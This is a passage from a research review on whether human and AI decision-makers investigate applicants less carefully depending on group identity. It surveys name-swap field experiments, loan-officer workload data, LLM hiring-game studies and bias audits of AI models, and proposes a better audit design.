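The difference in first clicks is borderline statistically significant, and the other two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some e-mails also mentioned that the applicant had been looking for work for 18 months. This reduced first clicks from 83% to 73%, and requests for the résumé from 27% to 18%. So employers also read less about applicants when the unfavourable signal had nothing to do with ethnicity, as the model predicts.

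Together, the experiments give good evidence that a name can change how much people read before they decide. They give weaker evidence for the model's more distinctive prediction, that the direction of this effect depends on how selective the market is. That evidence comes from comparing one rental market with two job markets, and rental and job markets differ in many ways besides selectivity.

### Loan officers under pressure

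The experiments varied applicants' names but not how hard it was for decision-makers to give them attention. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this becomes harder. It uses the records of 145,982 applications for personal and small-business loans at a large Chinese bank. In 2013 and 2014, 92 officers at the bank's headquarters reviewed these applications and approved 34% of them. The median review took 18 minutes, though an application and its supporting documents could run to hundreds of pages.

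The trait in this study is socioeconomic status, not race. Huang and colleagues measured social status by whether the applicant worked in the public sector and whether she was a registered local resident or a migrant. They measured economic status by home ownership, regular pay, and certificates of employment and income. The officers told the researchers they used such labels to decide how to divide their time.

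The study's internet appendix gives a median review time of 12 minutes for applicants of low social status and 25 minutes for those of high social status, with averages of 25 and 37 minutes. These differences alone don't show that status caused the officers to read less, because low-status applicants may more often have had a problem on the first page that justified a quick rejection.

Changes in workload provide a better test. A program assigned the applications, and officers could not control how many they received. The bank did not disclose how the program worked, but the researchers found no sign that it gave busy officers weaker applicants. If officers cut their reading time on busy days by more for low-status files than for high-status ones, the content of the files is unlikely to be the reason.

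Between the least busy tenth of the data and the busiest, review time fell by about 41% for applicants of low social status and about 31% for those of high social status. (Huang and colleagues give these as 53% and 38%, but those figures are differences in logarithms.) The approval rate for low-status applicants, which averaged only 18%, fell by about 8 percentage points, while the rate for high-status applicants hardly changed.

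Officers can partly choose how many files they finish in a day, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the variation in workload that came from the bank's assignments. Review time fell less than half as much as in the first analysis, but it still fell more for low-status applicants. Their approval rate fell by about 4 percentage points, while the rate for high-status applicants rose by 4 or 5. Huang and colleagues suggest that busy officers approved some very high-status applicants without careful review. This fits the model, in which decision-makers with less attention to spare have more reason to reject people from weak groups, and accept people from strong ones, without looking.

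The result for approvals is less secure than the one for review time. The researchers grouped applicants using labels weighted by how well they predicted approval in the same data. In one check, they defined the groups from the first half of the data and tested the effect on the second half. The gap in review time still widened on busy days, as did the approval gap by economic status, but the approval gap by social status did not measurably widen.

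The data also don't include repayments, so nobody can say how many good borrowers the officers rejected. They probably rejected some, since 47% of the rejected low-social-status applicants had a higher income than the median approved high-status applicant, and 32% had less debt relative to income.

### Other explanations

What landlords viewed on minority applicants' websites suggests that they were worried about the rent rather than just curious. Among landlords who opened the website, the largest difference was in the box about the applicant's job, which 86% opened for minority applicants and 73% for majority applicants. A landlord worried about the rent would look there first, while a curious one might be equally interested in the person's age or marital status. Landlords also used what they learned about education and work, which changed their invitations to minority applicants but hardly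 affected their invitations to majority applicants.

Unconscious aversion is harder to exclude. In its simple form, it predicts that people will look away from minority applicants everywhere. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in an early version of the paper, pointed out that the landlords did the opposite. The German results also count against it to some extent, because an automatic reaction should mostly affect quick acts such as clicking, but the gap was larger for writing an e-mail. However, that larger gap might also have arisen because employers who blamed the applicant for the broken link were less forgiving of a Turkish one. The two accounts are also compatible, as the researchers acknowledge, since a recruiter might learn from experience which files are worth reading, then apply that habit without thinking.

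Other evidence suggests that people don't always divide their attention in their own interest. *Racial Attention Deficit* reports that White Americans were less likely to follow a Black peer's example, even when doing so would have led them to a better decision. They also rated Black peers as less competent. Following an example is different from reading an application, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that decision-makers direct their attention wherever it benefits them.

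People may be optimising using false beliefs. The model assumes that the employer knows each group's true average, but Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) point out in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that people's beliefs about groups may often be wrong. In the worked example, suppose an employer thinks a group's mean is 1 below the threshold when it is really 0.5 below. The employer will not look at the group's files, and will wrongly reject 31% of its members rather than the 16% it expects. It will never discover the mistake, because the evidence is in the files it does not open.

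A false belief can even become true. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* describes a model with two groups that are identical at the start. If employers pay less attention to one group, its members have less reason to invest in skills, which in turn justifies paying them less attention. Under some conditions, this outcome is the most profitable for employers.

Another explanation is that employers find minority applicants' files harder to interpret, perhaps because they don't know the schools or previous employers, and so would learn less from the same effort. In the published model, this reduces attention in both kinds of market, so it cannot by itself explain why landlords read more about minority applicants and employers read less.

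Bartoš and colleagues also surveyed about 90 landlords and 90 human resources managers. Both groups expected minority applicants to be worse, which supports the model's main assumption. Landlords thought that minority and majority applicants' websites would be equally informative. Managers thought that minority résumés would be slightly less informative, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Less informative applications may therefore explain part of the gap in hiring, but probably not the gap in housing.

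The remaining problem is that renting out a flat differs from hiring in more than selectivity. A landlord may care more about the choice because he or she may have more contact with a tenant than a human resources manager has with a new employee. Greater stakes should increase attention to everyone, so they would not explain why the ranking of the groups reversed, but some other difference between the markets might. A better test would vary selectivity within one market. Bartoš and colleagues could not do this because the Czech employers' invitation rates were too low in every type of job.

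### What carries over to an AI agent

The model's arithmetic applies to any decision-maker that uses limited resources to get information, including an AI agent with a compute budget (a limit on the tokens, tool calls or money it may use). Suppose a developer programs an agent to open an attachment only when the chance of changing the decision justifies the resources needed. If the agent's expectations about applicants depend on their names, it will investigate some groups less than others, even if it applies the same rule to everyone and nobody intended the difference. The timing result would also apply, since an agent that reads the name first can use it to decide what else to read.

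It is an assumption that real agents work this way. A language model stops investigating when it produces a verdict, and nothing requires it to compare costs and benefits first. Training that rewards correct answers and penalises long ones might lead it to compare them, but the studies in this section contain no evidence on whether it does.

The direction of the gap is also uncertain. Employers and landlords in these experiments expected less of minority applicants. But the instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues audited chose Black candidates and women slightly more often than comparable White candidates and men, and chose disabled candidates less often. If those choices reflect expectations about quality, an agent in a cherry-picking market would read more about Black candidates and women, and less about disabled candidates. The choices may instead reflect training to avoid certain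 kinds of bias, in which case they may be a poor guide to what the agent would read.

The effect of workload depends on how a company sets the agent's budget. A loan officer who spends longer on one file has less time for the next. The same trade-off applies to an agent that must share one allowance among 500 applicants, but not to an agent with a fixed allowance for each applicant. Huang and colleagues suggest that automated underwriting could help low-status borrowers because algorithms have little or no shortage of attention. This is plausible for a formula that uses the same fields from every application, but an agent that uses up part of its allowance on each document it opens is more like the loan officer.

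Another limit is that none of these studies found unequal attention alongside balanced decisions. Czech landlords and employers invited fewer minority applicants, and the Chinese loan officers approved 52% of applicants with high social status but 18% of those with low status. The German experiment did not measure decisions, but Bartoš and colleagues took the names from an earlier experiment in which employers called back applicants with German names 14% more often.

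The model does not produce balanced decisions in the worked example either, since the acceptance gap is 31 points in both markets. Balanced decisions could arise in a simple extension where the cherry-picking employer must accept 31% of each group and knows this in advance. It then needs to find the best 31% of the disadvantaged group, and choosing them well instead of at random is worth 0.352 per applicant. This value is the same for both groups and far exceeds the cost of 0.12, so the employer would look into everyone.

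But if a company lets an agent read as it likes and only balances the totals afterwards, the balancing gives the agent no incentive to read. The agent leaves the disadvantaged group's files unopened, and the company then fills the 31% more or less at random. The selection rates match, but 84% of the people the company accepts from that group are below the threshold, and it rejects more than two thirds of the group's qualified members.

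## Stopping too early and relying on the group

In the attention model, a group loses out because the decision-maker investigates its members more or less than it investigates other people. A group can also lose out when the decision-maker gives everyone the same attention but stops too soon, then fills the gaps in what it knows about each person with its beliefs about that person's group.

Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a pool of applicants are qualified, and an employer knows this but opens no files. Its best guess is to accept every man and reject every woman. It gives both groups the same attention, but it rejects every qualified woman and no qualified man. Now suppose the employer sees one test result per applicant, which is right 75% of the time. The result is accurate enough to outweigh either group's average, so the employer does best by following the test. A qualified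 woman then has the same 75% chance of being accepted as a qualified man.

### Buying evidence about candidates

Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, put people in almost exactly this situation. They first gave 200 people a short mathematics and science test and classed the top half as "above the bar", or strong. They then divided these people into four pools, each with 25 men and 25 women. In the first pool, 60% of the men and 40% of the women were strong. In the second, 40% of the men and 60% of the women were strong. In the third, 60% of each sex were strong, and in the fourth, 40% of each.

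Then 3,200 online evaluators each judged five candidates from a single pool, and they knew the shares for that pool. Each profile gave only the candidate's sex and four trivial preferences, such as beach or mountain holidays. After making a first guess, half of the evaluators could buy up to five signals about the candidate, one at a time for 5 cents each, and stop when they liked. The other half had to look at all five. Each signal was positive 75% of the time for strong candidates and 25% of the time for weak ones.

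One evaluator in ten received a bonus of $7 if a randomly chosen verdict was correct or 50 cents if it was wrong. Skipping signals saved no time, because evaluators had to do a dull task of similar length for each signal they skipped.

The evaluators who had a choice bought too few signals. They bought none in nearly a quarter of cases, and the median was two, although someone trying to maximise expected winnings would always have bought at least three. They misjudged about 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for evaluators who had to see every signal. They could have done as well by buying one signal per candidate and following it.

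Across the four pools combined, the candidate's sex made no significant difference. Evaluators who could choose judged 54% of men and 53% of women to be above the bar. They also bought about as many signals in pools where the sexes differed as in pools where they did not.

Acceptance rates depended on how a candidate's group compared with the other one. When 60% of a candidate's group were strong, evaluators accepted 61% of its members if the other group was equally good and 67% if it was weaker. When 40% were strong, they accepted 46% if the other group was equally weak and 40% if it was better. The other group's results are irrelevant to how good a candidate is, and they had no measurable effect on the verdicts of evaluators who had to see all five signals.

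Part of the reason is when evaluators stopped buying signals. In the unequal pools, they were about 5 percentage points less likely to buy a second signal if the first one matched the group's average, compared with about 1 point in the equal pools. Evaluators who bought nothing were also more influenced by the comparison between groups in their first guesses, so they had the greatest need for the evidence they skipped.

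Seeing more evidence did not entirely solve the problem, because evaluators also interpreted it differently. When evaluators had to see all five signals, a positive first signal raised their opinion of a candidate from a 40% group less if the other group was stronger.

Evaluators made more mistakes about atypical candidates, meaning strong candidates from a weaker group and weak candidates from a stronger one. They judged 76% of these candidates correctly, compared with 83% of typical candidates. When the groups in a pool differed, mistakes about atypical candidates rose by 7 points among evaluators who could choose and 3 points among those who could not. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because evaluators did better on typical candidates.

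Of the experiments on people described so far, this one comes closest to showing balanced averages alongside misjudged individuals. In the unequal pools, evaluators who could choose accepted 40% of the weaker group, exactly the share who were strong. But if they misjudged about a quarter of this group too, a rough calculation suggests that for every 100 members they rejected about 12 of the 40 strong candidates, or three in ten, and accepted about 12 weak ones instead.

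Men and women were balanced overall only because women were the weaker group in one pool and the stronger group in another. Within an unequal pool, evaluators accepted about 67% of one sex and 40% of the other, a gap that any auditor of that pool would flag. The evaluators were also told the exact shares, which an employer usually doesn't know, and Coffman and colleagues think this may have kept the evaluators' own stereotypes about women and mathematics out of the results.

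Stopping equally early for everyone is not unequal deliberation under the working definition, because the effort is the same. But these evaluators also stopped sooner when the evidence matched the group's average, and they gave less weight to good news about a group that was behind. These differences in the quality of deliberation changed what evaluators knew about a candidate or how they weighed it.

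### Learning about groups from past choices

A decision-maker can also have too little experience with a whole group. An employer sees only how the people it hires perform, so an employer who rarely hires from one group has little chance to correct a false belief about it.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) showed that such beliefs can arise without any initial prejudice. They invented a place called Toma City with four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose a member of one group to help with a small business and earned a point if that person helped. Members of every group helped 90% of the time, but the participants did not know this.

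Suppose a simple learner estimates a group's chance of helping as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of times it has tried the group and s is the number of successes. Its estimates for all four groups start at 1/2. If it tries a Tufa first and succeeds, its estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, and after another success to 3/4. The other three estimates stay at 1/2, so it has a reason to keep choosing Tufas. Since Tufas help 90% of the time, it seldom has a reason to switch. This is a sensible way to earn points, but it leaves the learner with poor estimates of the groups it neglected.

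People behaved in much the same way. In the first experiment, participants who made their own choices picked their favourite group about 22 times on average and their least favourite about 5 times. They estimated that the favourite would help 86 times out of 100 and the least favourite 42 times. Other participants watched a program choose each group equally often, and their estimates ranged only from 76 to 93. A second experiment with about 2,000 people found the same pattern, with a smaller difference between the two conditions.

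A follow-up, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), turned this into a hiring game with 20 real occupations. Participants now generalised between similar jobs. Someone who had found that Rekus made good custodians would also hire them as cashiers and dishwashers. As a result, participants sorted the groups into different kinds of work.

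### Language models in the hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the same hiring game to language models. It works as follows:

1. The instructions tell the model that it is a hiring consultant in Toma City, that it will fill 40 positions, and that it earns a point for each good hire.
2. Each round announces one job and four new applicants, one from each group. The model learns nothing else about them.
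3. The model picks an applicant, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.
4. The model learns whether that person was a good fit, but not how the other three would have done. This result stays in its prompt for later rounds.

In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit for any job. The 20 jobs fall into four types. Lawyers and bankers belong to one, doctors and teachers to another, childcare aides and receptionists to a third, and janitors and cashiers to the last.

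The researchers used a stratification index to measure how far the model sorted groups into job types. For each group, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that went to the four job types. The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which has a maximum of 2. The index is 2 minus the average entropy across groups, averaged over repeated games. It is 0 if every group does every type of job equally often, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 if each group does only one. By a rough calculation, purely random hiring would score about 0.25 rather than 0, because 40 hires are rarely spread perfectly evenly.

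Overall, language models sorted the groups more strongly than human players did. This sorting developed during the game, as the models did not start with ideas about what Tufas or Wekis are good at. When the researchers asked them to fill single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, and combined the answers, the scores were between 0.03 and 0.23.

Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones from the same families, even though newer models do better on standard bias tests that ask isolated questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw sharper conclusions from past results, which is harmful when those results are a few lucky or unlucky hires. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) similarly found that, in simulations with real social groups, more advanced models showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias in their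 decisions. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the sorting:

- They lowered every applicant's chance of success to 10%, so that the first group tried would usually fail. This helped some models a lot, especially when they reasoned first. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o more realistic chances that varied by job, its score was still 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.
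- They added personal details in a version of the game about placing refugees in cities. Giving each person's age and education lowered the average score by 0.70, while giving hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.
- They asked the model to be fair, or told it that it or the city valued fairness or diversity. These instructions sometimes helped, but much less than changing the reward.
- They paid a bonus for variety, equal to 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of people from that group the model had already hired for that type of job. Nearly every model then scored below both random hiring and people who were offered the same bonus. Google's Gemini was the exception.

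The bonus works because it rewards the model for trying groups it would otherwise neglect. But in another test, where each group really was suited to a different type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

One result is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems. In a version where each group succeeded 90% of the time in its best type of job and 75% in its worst, two models identified the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 didn't help. But with 16 combinations of group and job type, 40 rounds allow only two or three tries of each, and 80 rounds allow five. Even a player who explored evenly could not reliably distinguish 90% from 75% with so few tries.

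### Knowing too little about a person or a group

The two kinds of ignorance need different checks. An agent could read every application in full and still never hire a Weki as a doctor because its first Weki doctor did badly. Another agent could hire equally from all four groups but choose individuals after reading only the first page of their files. An auditor could find the second problem in a log of opened documents, but could find the first only by examining a series of decisions.

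In the Toma City game, the model can't investigate individuals. The four applicants in a round differ only in their group, and the model can learn more about a group only by hiring from it.

Having too little experience of a group is therefore not in itself unequal deliberation. In each round, the model receives the same information about all four applicants and evaluates them together. The group label affects the choice, and the model has less experience of some groups than others, but that difference comes from its earlier decisions rather than from its work on the present case. If the model passes over a Weki because of this history, the natural complaint is about the decision rather than the deliberation.

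This conclusion depends on what counts as a case. If a company gives people trial shifts before deciding whom to employ permanently, the trials are a form of investigation, and offering fewer of them to one group because of its members' names would meet all three conditions. One could also treat the 40 hires as a single investigation into which groups suit which jobs, but the definition concerns how a decision-maker treats an individual's case.

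Limited experience can still lead to unequal deliberation later. An agent that has come to believe Wekis make poor doctors may decide their applications for medical jobs aren't worth opening. Investigating too little can also lead to inaccurate beliefs. Coffman and colleagues describe an employer who starts with accurate beliefs that 60% of men and 40% of women are strong, investigates too little, and hires 65% of the men and 40% of the women. If the employer treats these hiring rates as evidence about quality, it starts the next round believing the gap is larger than it is. They present this as speculation, and their experiment covered only one period.

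Overall selection rates can also hide the sorting. A model could hire ten people from each group in 40 rounds and put all the Tufas in banking and all the Wekis in cleaning. The groups would have equal selection rates, but the stratification score would be the highest possible. An auditor would have to separate the results by type of job to see the sorting.

### From an invented town to real screening

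A sceptic could reply that this game has little to do with how companies screen applicants. Real applicants have files, and employers may wait months to learn whether someone was a good hire. Many screening systems never receive that information, and an agent that starts each application with no record of earlier ones can't form a belief about a group in this way. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske also caution against applying their results broadly outside the laboratory.

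In additional tests, the effect didn't depend on one story or on a plain chat format. Models sorted groups about as strongly when they assigned refugees to cities or conscripts to military branches. Two models also did so when they ran as agents, with GPT-4o scoring 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.42. But the agents' only tool assigned people to jobs, so they couldn't use it to look anything up about those people.

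The refugee test partly supports the sceptic, since relevant personal details reduced the sorting for most models. A full application contains far more than age and education and might reduce the sorting further, but only if the agent reads the application. Stopping early and having limited experience of a group could therefore be worse together than separately, though neither experiment tested the combination.

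Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs associated with stereotypes about each. The two models they tested scored between 1.21 and 1.52. These results counter the objection that models would behave well with real groups. But the models made similar assignments each time they played, which weakens the case for the proposed mechanism because it suggests that they mostly applied stereotypes they already had instead of learning new ones from lucky or unlucky hires.

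The harm a bias would do across many employers depends partly on its source. In the invented game, chance helps determine which group ends up in which job, so a group that one employer's agent neglects might be favoured by another's. Existing biases are more likely to favour the same groups everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring choices by models from ten providers and found that further training after the initial stage made them 3.6% less likely to choose older workers. It describes this bias as uniform across models and links it to greater inequality in how often different groups are excluded across the whole labour market. Those models answered multiple-choice questions and did not learn from earlier hires, so the result supports the concern about real screening but does not show that too little exploration causes the bias.

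## What tests of AI systems have found

Most audits of language models put the whole file in the prompt, so the model cannot choose how much to investigate. In one condition of AgentFairBench, a benchmark built by Morla and colleagues, the model has a little choice because it can ask for more information about a person before deciding.

### Requests for more information

The benchmark uses invented profiles of 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. Each profile is 40 to 75 words long and includes no name, age, pronoun or location. The researchers made six copies of each profile and gave each copy a name that signals a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They sent every copy in a separate request so the model could not notice that it was judging the same profile six times. In June and August 2026, they collected 7,909 decisions from four models: Anthropic's Claude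 Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

They also varied whether the instructions told the model to decide directly, reason step by step, or simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. In the information-request version, the model could decide immediately or first request one more item, such as a reference check. Its response stated whether it was requesting the item, then gave a provisional decision.

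Claude Haiku asked for more information about job applicants at these rates:

| Group the name signals | Requests in 60 calls | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 16.7% | 9.3–28.0% |
| Black men | 8 | 13.3% | 6.9–24.2% |
| White men | 6 | 10.0% | 4.7–20.1% |
| Hispanic women | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6–18.1% |
| Hispanic men | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6–18.1% |
| White women | 5 | 8.3% | 3.6–18.1% |

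All the intervals overlap. To test the groups together, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each set of six copies and recalculated the rates. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 78% of shuffles (p = 0.78), so chance easily explains the differences. Haiku's requests about loan applicants and patients showed no significant differences either. Neither did Llama's requests for more information, although they appeared in 42 to 50% of its hiring calls.

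This is weak evidence that Haiku treats the groups equally. By a rough calculation that ignores the matching, a comparison of two groups with 60 calls each would detect a difference between true rates of 10% and 20% only about one time in three, and between 10% and 30% about four times in five. The two groups with Black names had the highest rates, which is consistent with either a modest tendency to ask for more evidence about Black applicants or no such tendency.

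The condition also measures only whether the model asked for references. No tool ran and the model received nothing back, so a request took no extra work and could not affect the decision. A model that asked for references equally often but read them less carefully for one group would have produced the same results. The researchers stored no reasoning text, so they could not compare how the models thought about different groups. They also tried this condition only on Haiku and Llama, so the result doesn't cover the two more capable models.

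The models' scores and decisions showed a few small differences. In four of 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions, the scores differed between groups more consistently than chance would explain. All four involved hiring, and candidates with White men's names had the lowest average scores, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to reason or to simulate a debate did not steadily widen the differences.

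### Why six groups always look different

Morla and colleagues' firmest result is mathematical, and it applies to anyone who counts tool calls or tokens. Suppose the length of an agent's reasoning about one file varies from run to run on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the applicant's name has no effect. Two runs with the same name differ by 113 tokens on average. But if an investigator runs the file once under each of six names, the longest and shortest runs differ by 253 tokens on average, because six runs are more likely than two to include an extreme one.

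An investigator who compares these figures for six groups will find that the gap between names is about 2.25 times the ordinary variation even if names have no effect, and may wrongly conclude that names matter. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of 2.4 as substantial disparity. The factor is 1.5 for three groups, 1.82 for four and 2.73 for ten. It depends little on the assumption that run lengths follow a bell curve. If most runs are short and a few are very long, as in an exponential distribution, the factor for six groups is 2.28.

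The same problem affects yes-or-no measures. Suppose an agent opens an applicant's references in a random 10% of runs, whatever the name. It will treat two copies of a file differently 18% of the time, but there will be at least one difference among six copies 47% of the time. An investigator who put a different name on each of the six copies could then wrongly report that the name affected whether the agent checked references for nearly half of the applicants.

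One remedy is to run identical copies repeatedly and estimate how large a gap would appear by chance in six runs. Testers need to make this estimate separately for each application, since an agent's token use may vary by 50 tokens on a simple one and 2,000 on a complicated one. Repetition matters because hosted models are inconsistent, with Haiku giving the same score on only 35% of repeated identical requests.

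A second remedy is the shuffling test, which looks for a consistent difference between groups. The investigator averages each group's token count across all files, finds the gap between the highest and lowest averages, and checks how often shuffling the labels within each file produces a gap that large. Averaging across files first is important because shuffling labels within a file can't change its longest or shortest run, so a test based on the gap within each file would never detect a difference.

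### When the decision is whether to investigate

A model's advice on whether a doctor should find out more, for example by ordering a scan, is evidence of how the model would investigate different patients. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested such advice in a *Nature Medicine* study, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

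The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and no further testing more often for those described as having a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the study, adds that this pattern held across all nine models and after correction for multiple testing. The models also directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

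These results are closer to direct evidence of unequal investigation than the null result in AgentFairBench, because only the patient's background changed and a scan would change what the doctor knew. The findings may differ partly because stating a patient's income or sexual orientation in the prompt gives a much stronger signal than a name does. However, the clearest result about scans concerns income, which most discrimination laws do not protect. The models also only recommended tests, which nobody carried out, so the study can't show whether a model would have reached a worse diagnosis for the patients it chose not to scan.

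### Tool calls in a working agent

In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) recorded how MedRAX, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, used working software tools. Its language model can call tools that, for example, detect diseases, outline organs or locate the part of an image that matches a phrase. The researchers ran MedRAX with five language models on 4,500 questions and compared how often one tool followed another for men and women, and for patients under and over 60.

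The sequences of tool calls differed more by sex than by age. In some comparisons, the agent called the locating tool repeatedly more often for men and older patients. Xu and colleagues suggest that questions about these patients may need more effort. Because that explanation is plausible, the study can't establish unequal deliberation. The X-rays came from different patients, and older patients may have more wrong with their lungs. The study's comparison was also based on the order of tool use, which can differ even when the agent does the same amount of work.

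The differences in accuracy are also hard to interpret. For most of the models, accuracy differed between younger and older patients by about 2 to 4 percentage points. But the researchers measured only the size of the gap, not its direction, so chance variation would tend to produce a gap above zero even if a model were equally accurate for both groups. On one of the two question sets, which has 2,000 questions balanced by age, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.8 points at an accuracy of about 50%.

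The study also suggests that the same tool may be less useful for some patients than for others, which a count of tool calls would not show. In the most extreme comparison, accuracy differed between groups by 50% on questions where the agent had used the organ-outlining tool. A gap that large may reflect a small number of cases, and because the agent chose when to use the tool, the groups' questions may have differed. But if a tool does work worse for one group, an agent that uses it equally often for everyone will still get less useful information about that group.

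### Summaries and search results

Hiring software often shortens or filters applications before anyone judges them, so the reader depends on the software's choices. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both steps using 1,700 résumés, swapping the first names to signal a Black or White man or woman. Some versions also included clubs or awards that suggested the applicant's background.

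Six language models, all from 2024 or earlier, summarised each résumé five times. The researchers compared the summaries' tone, readability and estimated reading time, after checking with human resources staff that such measures reflected real preferences. Mixtral 8x7B had the largest differences by race, with about 17% of the statistical tests comparing summaries by race showing a significant difference. One model showed no differences by race, and differences by sex were at or near zero in all six.

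Keita and colleagues did find differences by sex. In 29 of their 30 tests, models used adjectives suggesting initiative and drive more for men than for women, though words about competence differed consistently in only 10 of 30. Seshadri and colleagues' measures could have missed such differences, because two summaries can be equally positive and easy to read even if one applicant "led" a project and the other "supported" it.

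A summary is part of an agent's deliberation if the agent uses it to make a decision. But measures of tone and readability don't show whether a summary omitted one of an applicant's qualifications, and such an omission would be the clearest sign that the model had considered that applicant less carefully.

The filtering step had larger effects. Seshadri and colleagues used software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, a common way to choose which ones to process further. Changing the name on a top-five résumé to signal a different race or sex pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time, on average. An applicant just below the cut-off would get no deliberation.

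However, changes unrelated to race or sex sometimes had a similar effect. The researchers replaced ten characters with those on neighbouring keys, removed line breaks, or swapped a name for another from the same group. Much of the instability may therefore come from software that is sensitive to any change. Some group patterns remained, but they differed between systems. White men were the largest group in the top tenth of results for 73% of advertisements in one system, while White women were the largest group for 48% in another.

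*Bias in the Tails* (2026) counts a change in a résumé summary as unusually large if it exceeds 95% of the changes caused by swapping names within a group. Some swaps between groups produced unusually large changes more than 5% of the time, but frequently in both directions. The average difference can therefore be near zero even when summaries change a great deal for individual applicants.

### The same facts, with and without reasoning

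Reasoning can have a similar effect on final decisions. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models descriptions of real people and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. They made two versions of each description, differing only in the person's sex or race, and ran both with reasoning on and off. They compared 41,404 pairs.

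The model gave the two copies different answers in 1.7% of pairs without reasoning and 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed 620 disagreements and created 3,508. By contrast, reasoning had made some models rely less on stereotypes in word-association tests. Pan and colleagues think earlier studies disagree because they measured different kinds of fairness on different tasks.

An audit of group averages would have missed most of this. Turning on reasoning changed the gap between the groups' rates of "yes" answers by at most 3.5 percentage points, and by 1.5 points or less in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap changed little because the new disagreements went in both directions. One exception was a model called QwQ-32B, whose new disagreements about reoffending included 269 pairs in which it predicted that only the non-White version would reoffend and 82 in which it predicted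 that only the White version would.

To see when the answers began to differ, the researchers stopped the reasoning at ten points and made the model answer immediately. In pairs that ended in disagreement, one copy usually kept its original answer while the other gradually moved to the opposite one. The model became very confident in both answers. In pairs where reasoning created the disagreement, the average difference in the probability of "yes" grew from 2 percentage points without reasoning to 84 at the end.

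This is some of the best evidence that deliberation can make the treatment of individuals depend on a protected trait while decisions stay roughly balanced between groups. It concerns the conclusions the reasoning reached, not its length, and the models had nothing to look up. It also doesn't show how much race and sex themselves mattered, because a long chain of reasoning may end differently after any small change in the prompt, much as the résumé rankings changed after a few typing errors. Testing copies of the prompt that differ only in an irrelevant detail would show how often this happens.

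### The experiment still missing

None of these studies combined matched cases, working tools, repeated runs, and a record of both effort and decisions. The repeated hiring game and the association test that counted reasoning tokens did not combine them either.

A better test would give an agent the first page of an application and let it open references and work samples, search for former employers, or ask questions. The tools would return the same stored documents regardless of the applicant's name. In some files, the attachments would contain evidence strong enough to reverse a good or bad impression from the first page. The researchers would know which applicants were qualified, so they could calculate error rates. The files should also be realistic. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias reduced hiring gaps in simple prompts but not in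 prompts with realistic detail.

The researchers could also vary how selective the agent must be, for example by telling it that the employer accepts one applicant in ten or nine in ten. This would test the attention model's prediction about selectivity within a single market, which the experiments on landlords and employers could not do.

The test would need many names for each group. AgentFairBench used five, which is too few to separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names. Names can also suggest other things about a person, such as where they were born. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names in their study, one judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings, and the other did so in 100%. Some matched sets should therefore contain several names from the same group, to show how much any change of name affects the agent.

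Vohra and Ravikiran used such placebo sets in their audit. They also varied the profiles so that no single prompt looked like a test of discrimination, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise one. Asking models to rank applicants together instead of rating them separately changed the results about as much as the applicants' race did. A new test should therefore use the format that employers use.

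AgentFairBench's simulations are a guide to how many runs a test needs. In them, 36 matched sets with three runs per copy had a 97% chance of detecting a shift in one group's scores equal to half the normal run-to-run variation. With six groups, this means 648 runs for each model and set of instructions. If token counts behaved like scores, the same number of runs would probably detect a 50-token difference in an agent whose counts normally varied by 100. More runs would help detect differences in rare events, such as referral to a human. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study that asked three Chinese models for diagnoses and further tests, repeated every prompt 25 times.

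For each run, the researchers should record the final decision, the documents opened, the wording of searches and questions, the reasoning tokens, and any change of model or referral to a human. They should choose one main measure in advance, because with this many, at least one is likely to differ by chance.

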